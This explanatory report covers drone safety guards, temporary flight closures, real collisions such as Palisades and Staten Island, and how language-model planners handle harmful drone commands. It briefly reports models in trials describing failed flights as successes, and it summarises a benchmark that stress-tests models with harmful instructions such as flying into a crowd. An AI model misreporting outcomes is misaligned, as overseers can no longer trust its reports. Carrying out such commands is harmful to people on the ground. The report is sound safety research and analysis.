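The third condition is the easiest to add, because the autopilot already measures both values. A developer could block any release while a drone that drops packages is above 5 m or moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and set different limits for a drone with a winch. This would prevent the 35 m throw in the worked example, but not a drop onto someone standing directly below a hovering drone.

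The guard has to rely on people to check the first condition, because a drone has no practical way to tell whether a sealed box contains shampoo or a corrosive chemical. The FAA says ground crews load packages by hand at the company's base, which gives them a chance to record the contents.

The same command to open a gripper can deliver medicine, smuggle drugs into a prison or attack someone, so the guard needs to check that the drop is authorised. As with consent to filming, it should check a separate record instead of taking the operator's word. Approvals should also expire, so that nobody can use last week's permission for a different package.

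Temporal logic can combine these conditions into a formal rule, but the guard also needs a response for when one of them fails. Keeping the package and flying home is usually safe if the drone has enough battery. The guard can therefore refuse a release more easily than many flight commands, since refusing a command to move may leave the drone over a crowd. A false alarm normally means a late parcel, but a delay is more serious for urgent medical deliveries, such as the FAA's example of a defibrillator.

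The guard should also check that the package has gone after a release. PX4 accepts either a sensor reading or a timer as a sign that a release is complete. If someone uses a joystick to close the gripper while the mission is opening it, the mission continues after a time limit even if the package is still attached. The drone could then fly home over houses with a loose package. If the guard cannot confirm a release, it should assume the drone is carrying an insecure load and choose a route or landing place that keeps the drone away from people.

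## Why do stored geofences miss temporary closures and emergency scenes?

Closed airspace ought to be the easiest hazard for a geofence to handle, because a closure is itself a boundary on a map. But the boundary can appear an hour after the drone's software last updated its map, and it can vanish the next day. Suppose closure i covers a region R_i from time a_i to time b_i. A flight breaks it if, at any moment t,

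x(t) ∈ R_i and a_i ≤ t ≤ b_i.

A guard can check this almost as quickly as it checks an ordinary fence, but only for the closures it knows about.

### How a closure reaches a drone

In the United States, a temporary flight restriction over a disaster normally starts with a request. The FAA's *Chapter 20. Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)* lists who can ask, including military commands, law enforcement agencies and the civil authorities that coordinate relief flights. An FAA official decides whether to issue the restriction. The manager of a regional air traffic control centre can close the airspace around a wildfire, but a closure meant to keep sightseers away needs approval from headquarters. The FAA then publishes a notice to pilots (NOTAM), which websites and apps pick up.

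| Step | What has to happen | How the drone can end up with an old map |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Someone at the scene asks for a closure | Nobody has asked yet |
| Decision | An FAA official approves it | The official is still checking the details |
| Publication | The notice appears in the FAA's system | The system or website leaves it out |
| Conversion | The app's developer turns it into a shape with start and end times | The software misreads the notice |
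| Download | The app fetches the new shape | The phone has no signal, or the user ignores the update |

On 18 April 2026, the FAA moved its notices to a new system because the 40-year-old one was close to collapse, according to AIN (2026), an aviation news service. The FAA's *Missing TFRs from Website* (2026) warned that some restrictions had disappeared from the agency's restrictions website after the switch, although pilots could still find them through its notice search. An app that relied on the website would have missed them. In an earlier failure, the FAA's map showed wrong information because a Windows user account had lost its connection to a server (AOPA's *FAA says online TFR map page errors fixed*).

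Closures also change after publication. AOPA, which represents private pilots, warns that fire closures are especially likely to appear suddenly and then change shape and hours. DJI's *Airport GEO Zones*, written for an older version of the company's geofencing, explains that temporary restrictions reach the pilot through the phone app. Without a signal, the app would presumably keep using the last restrictions it downloaded, and many wildfires burn where coverage is poor.

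Even a perfect map doesn't show which aircraft may enter a closed area. Aircraft working for the official in charge of a fire can. Avitt (2026) reports in *Busy airspace* that the US Forest Service increased its own drone flights at active incidents by 2,483% between 2019 and 2025. A guard that applied the closure to every drone would block these flights too.

### Emergencies without a closure

Suppose a drone's app updates at 14:00, a fire starts at 14:20 and the FAA closes the airspace at 15:00. A drone that takes off at 14:40 may meet firefighting helicopters in airspace that is still officially open, and a faster feed would not help because there is no closure to send yet. A drone that takes off at 15:10 violates a closure that its app has not received, and here a faster feed would help.

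A medical helicopter can land beside a crashed car, load a patient and leave within half an hour, before anyone has requested a closure, so there may never be an official boundary. Even a guard with a perfect connection would correctly find no closure and let a drone film the hillside next to the landing site.

Interfering with firefighting can be illegal even when no closure is in place. In its statement on the 2025 Los Angeles fires, the FAA (2025) noted that interfering with firefighting on public lands is a federal crime, punishable by up to 12 months in prison. It described a separate civil penalty of up to $75,000 for interfering with emergency operations when a temporary restriction is in place.

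A guard could look for other signs of an emergency, such as smoke in the camera image or a helicopter's position broadcast. Emergency dispatchers could warn it even earlier, because they usually hear about a crash before the FAA does. But a public feed of every ambulance call would compromise patients' privacy and might draw drones to the scene. A safer feed would mark only a rough area for each emergency and remove it after an hour or so.

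### The Palisades collision

On 9 January 2025, while a wildfire burned in Pacific Palisades, Los Angeles, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top floor of a car park in nearby Santa Monica to look at the damage. He flew it at least 2,500 m towards the fire and lost sight of it, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). At that distance, a drone 30 cm wide spans about 0.4 arcminutes, less than half the smallest angle that someone with normal eyesight can make out.

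The drone hit a Super Scooper, a plane that collects water from lakes or the sea and drops it on fires. The government of Quebec had supplied the plane, which had two crew members on board. It landed safely with a hole of about 3 by 6 inches (8 by 15 cm) in its left wing.

AIN (2025) identified the aircraft as a DJI Mini 3 Pro drone and a Canadair CL-415. The drone weighed less than 250 g, light enough to avoid the injury test in the US rules on flying over people. A drone's low weight protects a plane much less than it protects people on the ground. A Forest Service pilot told Avitt that he flies at about 150 miles per hour over fires. At that speed, a 0.25 kg drone would hit the plane with about 560 J, more than twice the energy of the 0.9 kg drone that fell from 30 m in the earlier example.

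*Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires* (NBC 7 San Diego) reported that officials stopped all firefighting flights for 30 minutes and that the damaged plane was out of service for four days. The repair cost at least $65,169.

Akemann agreed to plead guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour, and to do 150 hours of community service for wildfire relief. On 15 September 2025, a federal judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison followed by 30 days of home detention, according to KESQ (2025). The judge also fined him $9,500 and ordered him to pay $147,000 in restitution for the repairs and the rent that Los Angeles County paid while the plane was grounded. Prosecutors had asked for 30 days in prison (Courthouse News, *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash*, 2025). Akemann's lawyer told the court that he had wanted to see whether a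 friend's house had burned down, and had not known that his drone had hit the plane.

When Akemann flew, the FAA had already closed the airspace to drones, and DJI's geofencing still blocked flights into some restricted zones. His lawyers said he had relied on the geofence and it had failed (PetaPixel's *Drone Pilot Who Flew Into Firefighting Airplane Attempts to Avoid Prison* (2025)). An outdated map, a missing closure or a software fault could explain such a failure. If the lawyers were right, the geofence may have done some harm, because a pilot who expects it to block illegal flights may treat a successful take-off as proof that the flight is legal.

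### DJI's change from blocks to warnings

Four days after the collision, DJI stopped blocking flights into restricted zones in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its apps would use the FAA's map data and show the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots get a warning in these zones but can dismiss it and fly on. DJI had made the same change in the UK and several EU countries, including France and Germany, in January 2024. It added Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June and planned to cover the rest of the EU in January 2025.

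DJI's reasons were that regulators hold the operator responsible and that none had made geofencing compulsory in the decade since DJI introduced it. DJI also said that the old zones around airports followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's data, and that pilots with instant FAA approval still had to wait for DJI staff to review their requests to unlock the drone (DJI).

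The delays mattered most to rescuers. Wayne Baker, who works with emergency services for DJI, gave the example of a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, with no time to deal with permissions. DJI had no documented case of such a delay causing a death, according to DroneXL (2025). The company denied that the change was a response to US politics and said it had planned the update months earlier.

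Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, 2025). Brett Schreiber, a San Diego lawyer, told NBC 7 that a warning is the least effective option and that DJI was choosing not to use technology it already had.

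A former member of a team that protected restricted airspace raised a more specific objection in Commercial UAV News. The writer recalled dozens of times when the team detected a DJI drone whose pilot kept switching it off and on, apparently trying to work out why the motors would not start. The delay let police reach the pilot before the drone took off. The writer agreed with DJI that pilots are responsible for checking the airspace, and noted that they could already bypass the old blocks with an unlock code or a hack.

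DJI's global policy chief, Adam Welsh, correctly argued that geofencing was never going to stop someone with bad intentions. But that doesn't address this objection, because the people switching their drones off and on were mostly confused or careless. DJI could have resolved the complaint about mismatched maps by using the FAA's data while keeping the blocks. The argument about rescuers is stronger, though a credential that unlocked the drone in advance would have removed much of the delay.

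The incident counts don't settle the dispute. NBC 7 reported 168 drone incursions over the Palisades and Eaton fires before DJI's change, compared with 125 over wildfires in the seven years from 2018 to 2024. The old system clearly missed many flights, but the figures don't show how many it stopped. Avitt gives 218 sightings over US wildfires in 2025, 184 of them at those two fires. The other 34 are nearly double the earlier average of about 18 a year. But the number of fires varies from year to year and detection is patchy, so the rise is weak evidence that the change led to more incursions.

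### The 2026 World Cup

Closures for the men's football World Cup were different because organisers knew the match times months in advance. Before the tournament, the Justice Department published the restrictions for Dallas. The airspace up to 3,000 feet and within 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) of the stadium would close from three hours before each match until three hours after it. A closure with a radius of 1 nautical mile would cover the fan festival every day, from an hour before it opened until an hour after it closed. DRONERESPONDERS, a group for emergency services that use drones, listed more than 100 further closures that applied only to drones.

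The stadium closure covers about 97 square kilometres, including many streets and gardens too far away to hear the crowd. If the match starts at 19:00, a drone that takes off at 15:50 for a 20-minute flight starts legally but is in closed airspace ten minutes later. A guard that checks only at take-off would permit the flight. The end of the closure also depends on when the match ends, so a guard that uses the timetable could reopen the airspace too early if the match goes to extra time.

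By 2 July, authorities had seized more than 500 drones across the country, according to Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026). The FBI seized 59 in Los Angeles over the 39 days of the World Cup (ABC7 Los Angeles, *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup*, 2026). In Houston, prosecutors charged four people over separate flights near the FIFA Fan Festival on 11, 13 and 18 June (ABC13 Houston, *4 people facing charges after violating flight restrictions near FIFA Fan Festival*, 2026). In Atlanta, prosecutors charged a man who allegedly recorded video of that city's festival from a nearby parking area (Justice Department, 2026).

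One of the four Houston defendants, a 26-year-old man, was allegedly trying to film his church. KWBU's *A Houston man allegedly flew a drone during the World Cup* (2026) reported that he flew a DJI Mavic 3 for about two minutes on 11 June, the tournament's opening day. Houston had no match that day, but thousands of people had gathered at the fan festival. Skores reported for CNN that, according to the criminal complaint, he had no remote pilot licence, had not registered the drone and had not checked for restrictions. He could face a year in prison.

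If the allegations are true, better data would have been enough to prevent this flight. The closure was already public, and a guard with a current list of closures could have kept the motors from starting. DJI now lets the pilot decide whether to take off. The seizures don't show whether blocking would have worked better overall, because there is no comparable tournament at which DJI drones still had the old blocks.

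### Live feeds and Remote ID

A live feed of closures would remove many of the delays between the FAA and the drone. A June 2025 presidential order gave officials 180 days to put notices and temporary restrictions online in an open format suited to drone geofencing (Federal Register (2025)). The FAA's new notice system is meant to exchange data in near-real time, according to *NOTAM Management Service (NMS)*.

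Some closures can't go into a public feed. Until April 2026, the FAA had a restriction that moved with federal agents and convoys from Immigration and Customs Enforcement. DroneXL (2026) reported that no flight-planning tool showed it in real time, because doing so would have revealed the agents' locations. *FAA Replaces Controversial Roving Drone TFR NOTAM After Legal Challenge* (Savino, 2026) notes that the FAA acknowledged that any drone flight risked breaking the restriction by accident. The FAA replaced the notice after pilots complained and challenged it in court, although Savino argues that the new version still puts pilots at risk.

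Remote ID cannot stop a flight, and pilots can switch it off on drones under 250 g. Engadget reported that the Palisades drone may not have been broadcasting, so the FBI had to find the pilot by other means. Commercial UAV News warned that many older drones probably don't comply with Remote ID.

After the collision, a task force with the FBI and local agencies used another system, which detects drones as they are switched on and locates their operators. It made 49 detections and intercepts in one day at the two Los Angeles fires, according to Avitt. Such a system can shorten an incursion, but even a short one can stop firefighting flights for up to 15 minutes.

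### When the drone doesn't know

A guard also needs a rule for when it can't tell whether the airspace is open. It can refuse the flight, ask someone or proceed. Suppose refusing a hobby flight costs the pilot $20 worth of enjoyment, and a collision costs the $147,000 that Akemann had to repay. Refusing is then worthwhile if the chance of a collision is above

20 / 147,000 ≈ 1 in 7,350.

The chance is probably far lower on an ordinary day, so refusing every flight without a signal would be hard to justify on these figures alone. But the figures leave out the risk to the crew and the homes that burn while planes are grounded. Refusing to fly is clearly the better choice near a fire, although it could lead to someone's death during a rescue.

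| Situation | A reasonable default |
|---|---|
| The list is a few minutes old and shows no closure | Proceed, and keep checking |
| The list is old and a connection is available | Refuse take-off until it updates |
| There is no connection and no sign of an emergency | Ask the pilot to check another source |
| There is no connection, but there is smoke or a helicopter nearby | Refuse take-off |
| The official in charge has authorised the flight | Proceed under that official's instructions |
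| A closure begins during the flight | Leave by the shortest safe route, or land |

The question to the pilot should be specific, such as "The map is nine days old. Have you checked today's restrictions?" A specific question is harder to dismiss without thinking than a general warning, although a pilot can still lie or guess.

Refusing a command is much safer when the drone is on the ground than in the air. If an area closes while the drone is inside it, holding position keeps the drone in the way, and the automatic route home may cross the busiest part of the area. The guard should therefore plan an exit before take-off.

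### Could the planner look it up?

A language-model planner with access to notices could check them before every flight, which the Houston pilot allegedly failed to do. It might also help with badly written notices. In *TFR Mix-up May Have Added to New York Violations*, Niles reports one pilot's complaint that the times and places pilots need come after several paragraphs on security risks.

A planner could look up a notice and still use it incorrectly. The FAA gave the time of its April 2026 system change as 0800Z, or 08:00 in Coordinated Universal Time, which was 4 a.m. in New York and 1 a.m. in Los Angeles. DroneServer's planner has no clock, so it would need a tool to check whether a closure had started. A planner could also report that the airspace was clear after a failed lookup, much as the models in the DroneServer trials reported failed flights as successes.

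The guard should therefore do the lookup itself whenever the planner calls for a take-off, and repeat it during the flight. The FAA plans to supply digital notice data to outside developers, according to its *NOTAM Management Service (NMS) FAQs*. If a closure arrives as coordinates and times, ordinary software can compare it with the route without interpreting prose. Yuan and colleagues' system divides the work similarly.

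Unlike the guard, the planner receives the operator's words, which can hint at an emergency. If Akemann had asked a planner to see whether a friend's house had burned down, the request would have suggested a fire even if the map was old. A careful model could have asked whether aircraft were still fighting it. "Film my church" contains no such clue, so in Houston the planner would have had to rely on the lookup.

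## How do drones meet low-flying aircraft below the legal ceiling?

Most airspace near the ground is always open to crewed aircraft, which can fly there without notice. The 400-foot (122 m) ceiling keeps drones away from most of this traffic, because US rules generally require aeroplanes to stay at least 500 feet up. But the rules have exceptions that let some aircraft fly lower, in the same airspace as drones.

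### Who flies below 400 feet?

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a 2017 collision quotes the US rule on minimum heights, which allows any aircraft to fly below the minimum to take off or land. Over open water and sparsely populated land, an aeroplane may also fly below the minimum if it stays at least 500 feet from every person, vessel, vehicle and structure. Helicopters may fly lower still if they do not endanger anyone on the surface.

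These exceptions cover a police helicopter searching for a suspect, an air ambulance landing beside a road, an Army crew in training and a crop sprayer working a few metres above a field. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, adds gliders and other small planes to the list of aircraft that often fly below 500 feet.

Aircraft near a landing site are low for longer than people may expect. An aeroplane on a typical 3-degree approach drops below the drone ceiling about

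122 / tan 3° ≈ 2,300 m

before it reaches the ground. Around large airports, drone pilots need permission to fly. Near an airfield in uncontrolled airspace, they need none below 400 feet, although they must keep clear of landing areas and the usual traffic routes. A helicopter landing on a road has no usual route for a map to show.

Confirmed mid-air collisions between drones and crewed aircraft are rare. NTSB officials told GAO that five of their 37 US drone investigations since 2006 involved one. That is few for a country where the FAA expected more than a million commercial drones by the end of 2025, so the ceiling probably helps a good deal. But the count excludes near misses and unnoticed or unreported collisions.

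### The Staten Island collision

At dusk on 21 September 2017, a drone and a piloted aircraft collided in flight near Staten Island, New York. According to Smithsonian magazine, the FAA called it the first confirmed collision of this kind in the US. The drone's pilot did not know about it until investigators contacted him.

He had launched a DJI Phantom 4 from the Brooklyn shore at 19:11. It climbed to 89 m and flew towards Hoffman Island, about 2.5 miles (4 km) away, while he followed it on a tablet map. At 19:14, two Army Black Hawk helicopters passed about a mile from him, in roughly the same direction as the drone, but he said he neither saw nor heard them.

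At 19:19:15, he pressed the return-to-home button. The drone turned back towards Brooklyn just as the helicopters were heading for their base. About a minute later, it hit the leading helicopter, which was flying at 274 feet (84 m). The co-pilot saw the drone and immediately tried to descend, but didn't have enough time.

The Black Hawk landed safely with a 1.5-inch (4 cm) dent in a main rotor blade and pieces of the drone lodged in the helicopter. The drone pilot waited about half an hour and assumed that his drone had malfunctioned and fallen into the sea. Investigators traced him through the serial number on one of the pieces, a motor.

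Both aircraft were at legal heights, so an altitude limit would not have separated them. Two temporary closures banned drones in the area but allowed the helicopters, so a map that included the closures could have kept the drone on the ground. But DJI had switched off temporary closures in its app because of a fault and had not told users. The pilot's tablet had no mobile data connection anyway.

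The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the drone pilot's failure to see and avoid the helicopter, because he had deliberately flown the drone out of sight. It also blamed his incomplete knowledge of the rules. He knew that helicopters often flew in the area but relied on the app to tell him whether he could fly.

The investigators found no fault in the drone. Its autopilot was flying it home as designed, and the route crossed the helicopter's path. The tablet showed the pilot the drone's position but not the helicopter's, which is roughly the information a language-model planner gets from telemetry.

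### What counts as "in sight"?

US rules require visual line of sight, meaning the pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone with unaided eyes well enough to know its location, height and direction. The pilot or observer must also watch for other aircraft.

Suppose the pilot is at p and the drone is at x. The drone is in sight if

|x − p| ≤ r, and nothing blocks the straight line from p to x.

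The distance r depends on the drone's size and colour, the light, the weather and the pilot's eyesight. It is shorter in haze, or when a dark drone is against a dark hillside.

A circular geofence uses a fixed number for r and usually the take-off point for p. If the pilot walks 200 m away, the circle stays where it was. A drone 80 m away behind a warehouse is inside almost any circle an operator would choose, but the pilot cannot see it.

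A guard could approximate the real condition better with the position of the pilot's phone, a 3D map of buildings and a weather report, but it still could not detect whether the pilot was looking up.

### How far away can people see a drone?

*Distance and Visual Angle of Line-of-Sight of a Small Drone* (2020) describes a field test with 24 people and a DJI Mavic Air, which measures 35 cm diagonally. Participants faced away while the drone flew to one of eight distances between about 150 and 500 m, then turned round, looked for it and rated how sure they were that they had seen it.

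The researchers fitted a curve to the answers. If P is the probability that someone definitely or probably sees the drone at a distance of d metres, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = 4.292 − 0.014d.

The probability falls to 50% at 307 m, or at 228 m if only "definitely" counts. The table shows predictions from the two fitted curves.

| Distance | Definitely or probably seen | Definitely seen |
|---|---|---|
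| 200 m | 82% | 59% |
| 300 m | 52% | 28% |
| 400 m | 21% | 10% |
| 500 m | 6% | 3% |

China's aviation authority defines line of sight as a radius of 500 m. In a pilot trial, none of the researchers could see the drone at that distance. An operator would have to keep the drone within about 150 m to have a 90% chance of seeing it, even on the more generous measure.

The same paper cites a 50% distance of 245 m for the Phantom 4, the model in the Staten Island crash. That figure comes from an experiment with 32 people, reported in *Line-of-sight in operating a small unmanned aerial vehicle* (2018).

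These distances may overstate how far away pilots can see a drone in ordinary flying. The Mavic participants averaged about 23 years old, had good eyesight and knew a drone was there. Every trial had a drone in the sky, so a lucky guess counted as a sighting. The researchers point out that someone who can see a drone several hundred metres away may be unable to judge its height or direction, which US pilots have to know. But a pilot who watches a drone fly away may be able to follow it further than someone who has just turned round to look for it.

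Sound was little help because, at a horizontal distance of 150 m, only two of the 24 people could hear the drone with its propeller guard off, and they heard it only indistinctly.

The angle that an object takes up in someone's view gives a rough way to apply the results to other sizes and distances. For an object of width S at a distance D, the angle is

θ = 2 arctan(S / 2D).

The 50% point for seeing the Mavic was a visual angle of 0.065 degrees. A Phantom 4 is about 33 cm across, so from 4 km away it spans less than 0.005 degrees, about a fourteenth of the Mavic's 50% point. The pilot in Brooklyn therefore had no realistic chance of seeing his drone near Hoffman Island.

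### Can the other pilot see the drone?

The crew of a low-flying aircraft cannot be relied on to spot a drone either. Oklahoma State University's *Aircraft pilots approaching a runway usually cannot spot an encroaching drone* (2019) describes an experiment in which qualified pilots flew towards a runway while a quadcopter flew or hovered nearby. They saw the drone in 12 of 40 encounters, and in only 3 of the 22 in which it was motionless.

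The pilots who saw the drone first noticed it when it was 213 to 2,324 feet (65 to 708 m) away, according to AIN's *Study* (2019). They would have had about 21 seconds to avoid a collision at the longest distance and, at the same speed, about two seconds at the shortest.

Drone software commonly responds to a problem by holding position, but a motionless object is hard to notice because it has no movement to draw the eye. A drone that stops when it detects a helicopter may become harder for the crew to see while staying in their way.

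### Who is watching when a model flies?

When a language-model planner issues the commands, someone still has to watch for other aircraft, because the planner can't do this with telemetry alone. A camera may not help much, since it usually points at whatever the operator wants to film and a helicopter can approach from behind. The operator may be reading the model's replies on a screen instead of watching the sky. A request such as "check the far end of the site" could also send the drone out of sight without anyone intending it.

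Suppose an observer notices a helicopter 1,000 m away, with the distance closing at 60 m/s (about 134 miles per hour). The time left is

t = 1,000 / 60 ≈ 17 s.

Some of this time passes before the drone moves, so ASSURE's *Validation of Visual Operation Standards for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023) treats spotting an aircraft and avoiding it as separate tasks. Its researchers flew light aircraft towards observers on the ground and recorded the distance at which the observers noticed the aircraft and how long they took to start an avoidance manoeuvre.

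In this hypothetical case, the observer and operator take 5 seconds to judge the danger and enter "descend now", and the planner takes another 3, near the slow end of the DroneServer measurements. The drone then descends at 3 m/s. The table compares this case with one in which a button sends the command straight to the autopilot, with a total delay of 2 seconds.

| Distance when noticed | Time to meeting | Descent through the planner | Descent with a direct button |
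|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 33 s | 76 m | 94 m |
| 1,000 m | 17 s | 26 m | 44 m |
| 500 m | 8 s | 1 m | 19 m |
| 300 m | 5 s | None | 9 m |

When the helicopter is 2,000 m away, the planner's delay hardly matters. At 500 m, the delay uses up nearly all the time before the helicopter arrives, so the drone barely moves. An emergency descent should therefore bypass the planner.

The guard can also make emergencies less likely. It could block any tool call that would take a small drone more than, say, 200 m from the operator's phone, unless the operator has permission to fly out of sight. The operator would still need to look up, so it is sensible to have a second person who only watches the sky.

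### Detect and avoid

Engineers can also automate the watching. "Detect and avoid" is the general name for systems that find other aircraft and keep the drone away from them.

The most common way to detect crewed aircraft near a drone is ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). A crewed aircraft with ADS-B Out transmits its position, height and velocity at least once a second, and an ADS-B In receiver on the drone or on the ground picks up the signal. Conventional radar updates a position every 5 to 12 seconds, and in that time a helicopter flying at 60 m/s covers 300 to 720 m.

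Software can then predict how close the two aircraft will come. If **r** is the helicopter's position relative to the drone and **v** is its relative velocity, and both keep flying straight at a constant speed, they are closest after

t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²,

and the distance between them is then |**r** + **v**t*|.

Suppose a drone is hovering and a helicopter is 4,800 m (3 miles) to the north and 100 m to the east, flying south at 60 m/s. The formula gives 80 seconds until the closest approach, when they will be 100 m apart. If the designer requires 600 m of separation, the drone must move 500 m west. This takes 50 seconds at 10 m/s, so the drone can get clear in time, but 17 seconds' warning would not be enough.

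This calculation is simple enough for a guard to run without the planner. In many systems, a person has to steer the drone away, but GAO reports that some drones can do so automatically. One drone operator told GAO that its drones detect ADS-B signals from a few miles away.

However, an ADS-B receiver cannot detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, so a lack of signals does not mean the sky is empty. Many of the aircraft that fly lowest are the least likely to broadcast. US rules do not require ADS-B Out on gliders and balloons without electrical systems, or on crop dusters and some helicopters that stay outside the airspace where it is mandatory. Police and military crews can get permission to switch it off for sensitive missions. Hills can also block the signal from a low-flying aircraft that does broadcast.

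Other sensors can detect silent aircraft, but the people GAO interviewed described problems with each.

| Sensor | How it detects aircraft | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Looks for aircraft in the image | Confuses them with birds; clouds can interfere; weaker at night |
| Microphones | Recognise engine and propeller sounds | Wind and road traffic add noise; best in quiet, remote places |
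| Ground radar | Measures reflected radio waves | Can have a short range and is hard to move, but works day and night |

Representatives of private and small-aircraft pilots say the safest current approach is to combine ADS-B In with one of these sensors. The second sensor also helps if someone jams GPS or an aircraft's transmitter fails. But a sensor carried on the drone adds weight, and a heavier drone does more damage in a collision. By December 2025, the FAA had approved over 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, and most relied on ADS-B In.

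Crewed aircraft have no equivalent way to detect drones. US rules generally prohibit small drones from transmitting ADS-B Out, partly because large numbers of them could overload its frequencies. Remote ID was not designed to help crewed aircraft detect drones, and one study found that some legal beacons have only a fraction of the range of others.

### The proposed Part 108 rule

US operators who want to fly a drone out of sight currently need individual permission. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for such flights. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg), including payload, and flying up to 400 feet above the ground, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025).

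The most disputed part of the Part 108 proposal is right of way. Small drones currently must give way to all other aircraft. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the proposal would give Part 108 drones priority in some places over crewed aircraft that are not broadcasting their position.

| Situation | Who gives way |
|---|---|
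| The crewed aircraft broadcasts through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative | Drone |
| The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | Drone |
| The flight is in Class B or C airspace, around busy airports | Drone |
| The flight is over the most densely populated areas | Drone |
| The crewed aircraft is silent and none of the above applies | Crewed aircraft |

Drones would have to be able to detect silent aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a drone could have priority over an aircraft it could not detect. The exception for landings mentions only airports and heliports, so a silent air ambulance landing on a rural road would apparently have to give way to a delivery drone.

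There are also "shielded areas", where the FAA expects little crewed traffic. NAAA (2026), the association for US crop-spraying pilots, argues that the rules for these areas conflict, because a drone would not have to yield there but a crewed aircraft that was broadcasting would keep its right of way. Neither pilot would then expect to give way. The association does welcome the proposed requirement for drones to keep anti-collision lights on throughout a flight, which it had sought for 12 years.

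The proposal drew about 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed right of way. The FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks in January 2026 to ask about right of way and tracking devices. Ryan reported that the final rule, due by 7 December, had been under White House regulatory review since 10 July.

### The case for drone operators

Drone operators argue that individual permissions cannot support a large industry. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by AUVSI, a trade association for makers and users of uncrewed vehicles, describes the present system as a patchwork that limits growth and slows innovation. The utility Southern Company has 29,000 miles of transmission lines to inspect, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2025). If pilots could see a drone for only 300 m in each direction along a line, they would have to stand at nearly 78,000 points to inspect the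 whole network.

Their second argument is that broadcasting is cheaper and more reliable than sensors. Some commenters told the FAA that the detection equipment in the proposal would be prohibitively expensive and had no proven safety benefit. Others said that requiring all low-flying aircraft to broadcast was the only workable way to prevent collisions. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost to pilots. It hopes pilots will use portable, low-cost transmitters instead.

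### The case for crewed aviation

AOPA replied that whoever brings a new risk into the airspace should pay to control it. It pointed out that over 17,000 US aircraft have no electrical system and cannot install ADS-B Out. Right of way has traditionally gone to the less manoeuvrable aircraft, and a balloon can hardly get out of a drone's way.

AOPA also doubts that portable transmitters are reliable enough to be the only protection, and government tests support this concern. A transmitter's signal depends on where the pilot mounts it, which way it points and how the aircraft is built, and GAO reports that signal losses from these factors can multiply. If a transmitter fails without warning, the drone will not detect the aircraft, but the pilot will still think that the drone must give way.

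Pilots have privacy concerns too. Some fear that the authorities could use the broadcasts to track them or to enforce noise rules.

While the FAA was collecting comments, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed into the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. Amazon said that neither the drones nor their technology was at fault, and added checks for moving obstacles such as cranes. AOPA said it was too early to speculate about the cause, but that the crashes raised fair questions about collision avoidance. They are only weak evidence about how well drones detect aircraft, because detecting a crane is a different problem from detecting a helicopter.

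Daleo (2026), in *The Great Drone Debate*, reports criticism of the proposal from some drone companies as well as from crewed aviation.

The operators are right that more broadcasting would help, and it seems reasonable to ask pilots who can use a cheap portable device to carry one. Giving a drone priority over an aircraft that isn't broadcasting can settle who was at fault, but it assumes that the other pilot can see the drone and move aside. In the runway experiment, pilots missed the drone 70% of the time, and they were not also trying to spray a field or land beside a car crash.

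An operator can set a stricter rule in the guard than the law requires. The guard could make the drone give way to every crewed aircraft it detects, even when the drone has priority, though this would occasionally delay the drone. To detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, the guard needs another sensor or a person watching the sky. Without either, it could keep the drone close to a tall structure that pilots already avoid, or prevent it from flying out of sight.

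## Do language models recognise a harmful drone command?

Many drones lack the sensors, maps and records that a guard would need to prevent these harms. A language-model planner can draw on a good deal of information about crowds, privacy and aviation law, so a developer might hope that the planner will refuse a harmful request before it reaches the guard.

Some orders are openly harmful, such as "fly into the crowd", and a planner can detect the harm from the words alone. Others sound harmless but have a harmful effect. For example, an order to take off, fly above the car and land would put the drone down on the car. A planner could predict this if it had the car's location.

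The harm can also depend on a fact the planner doesn't have. If a groundskeeper asks for the playing field to be filmed on the day of a concert, and the planner has no access to a camera feed or events calendar, even a perfect model could not recognise the danger. The best it could do is ask whether anyone is on the field. Most tests include the hazard in the model's input, so they provide little evidence about how models handle this case.

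### An early test with simulated drones

The order about the car comes from Tang, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*. They gave models over 400 instructions, covering deliberate attacks, unintended harm, breaches of regulations and ordinary flying. The models wrote Python code for a drone, and the researchers ran it in a simulator. The prompt listed the objects in the scene, including a car and a crowd, and set a no-fly zone, a 120 m ceiling, a speed limit and a ban on flying over people.

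Two judges, both running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, assessed the responses. One checked whether the code matched the instruction, and the other whether a model that wrote no code had refused for safety or had simply misunderstood. The researchers then calculated six scores. Five measured collision avoidance, regulatory compliance, working code, understanding of instructions and success at ordinary tasks. The sixth, "self-assurance", was

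(refusals + safe distances kept + collisions avoided) / (deliberate and unintentional attack instructions).

GPT-3.5 scored 12.5% on self-assurance. When the researchers added ten examples of safe responses to its prompt, the score rose to 87.2%. The higher score probably overstates the improvement, because some examples closely resembled the test instructions. One of the examples was itself unsafe. It sent the drone to 5 m above the crowd and called this a safe distance, although the same prompt banned flying over people.

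Unintended harm remained difficult to spot, even with the examples, and larger models didn't solve the problem. Among three sizes of Meta's CodeLlama, the refusal rate for deliberate attacks rose from about 45% for the smallest to over 85% for the largest, but the rate for unintended harm was only about 42% for both of the larger versions.

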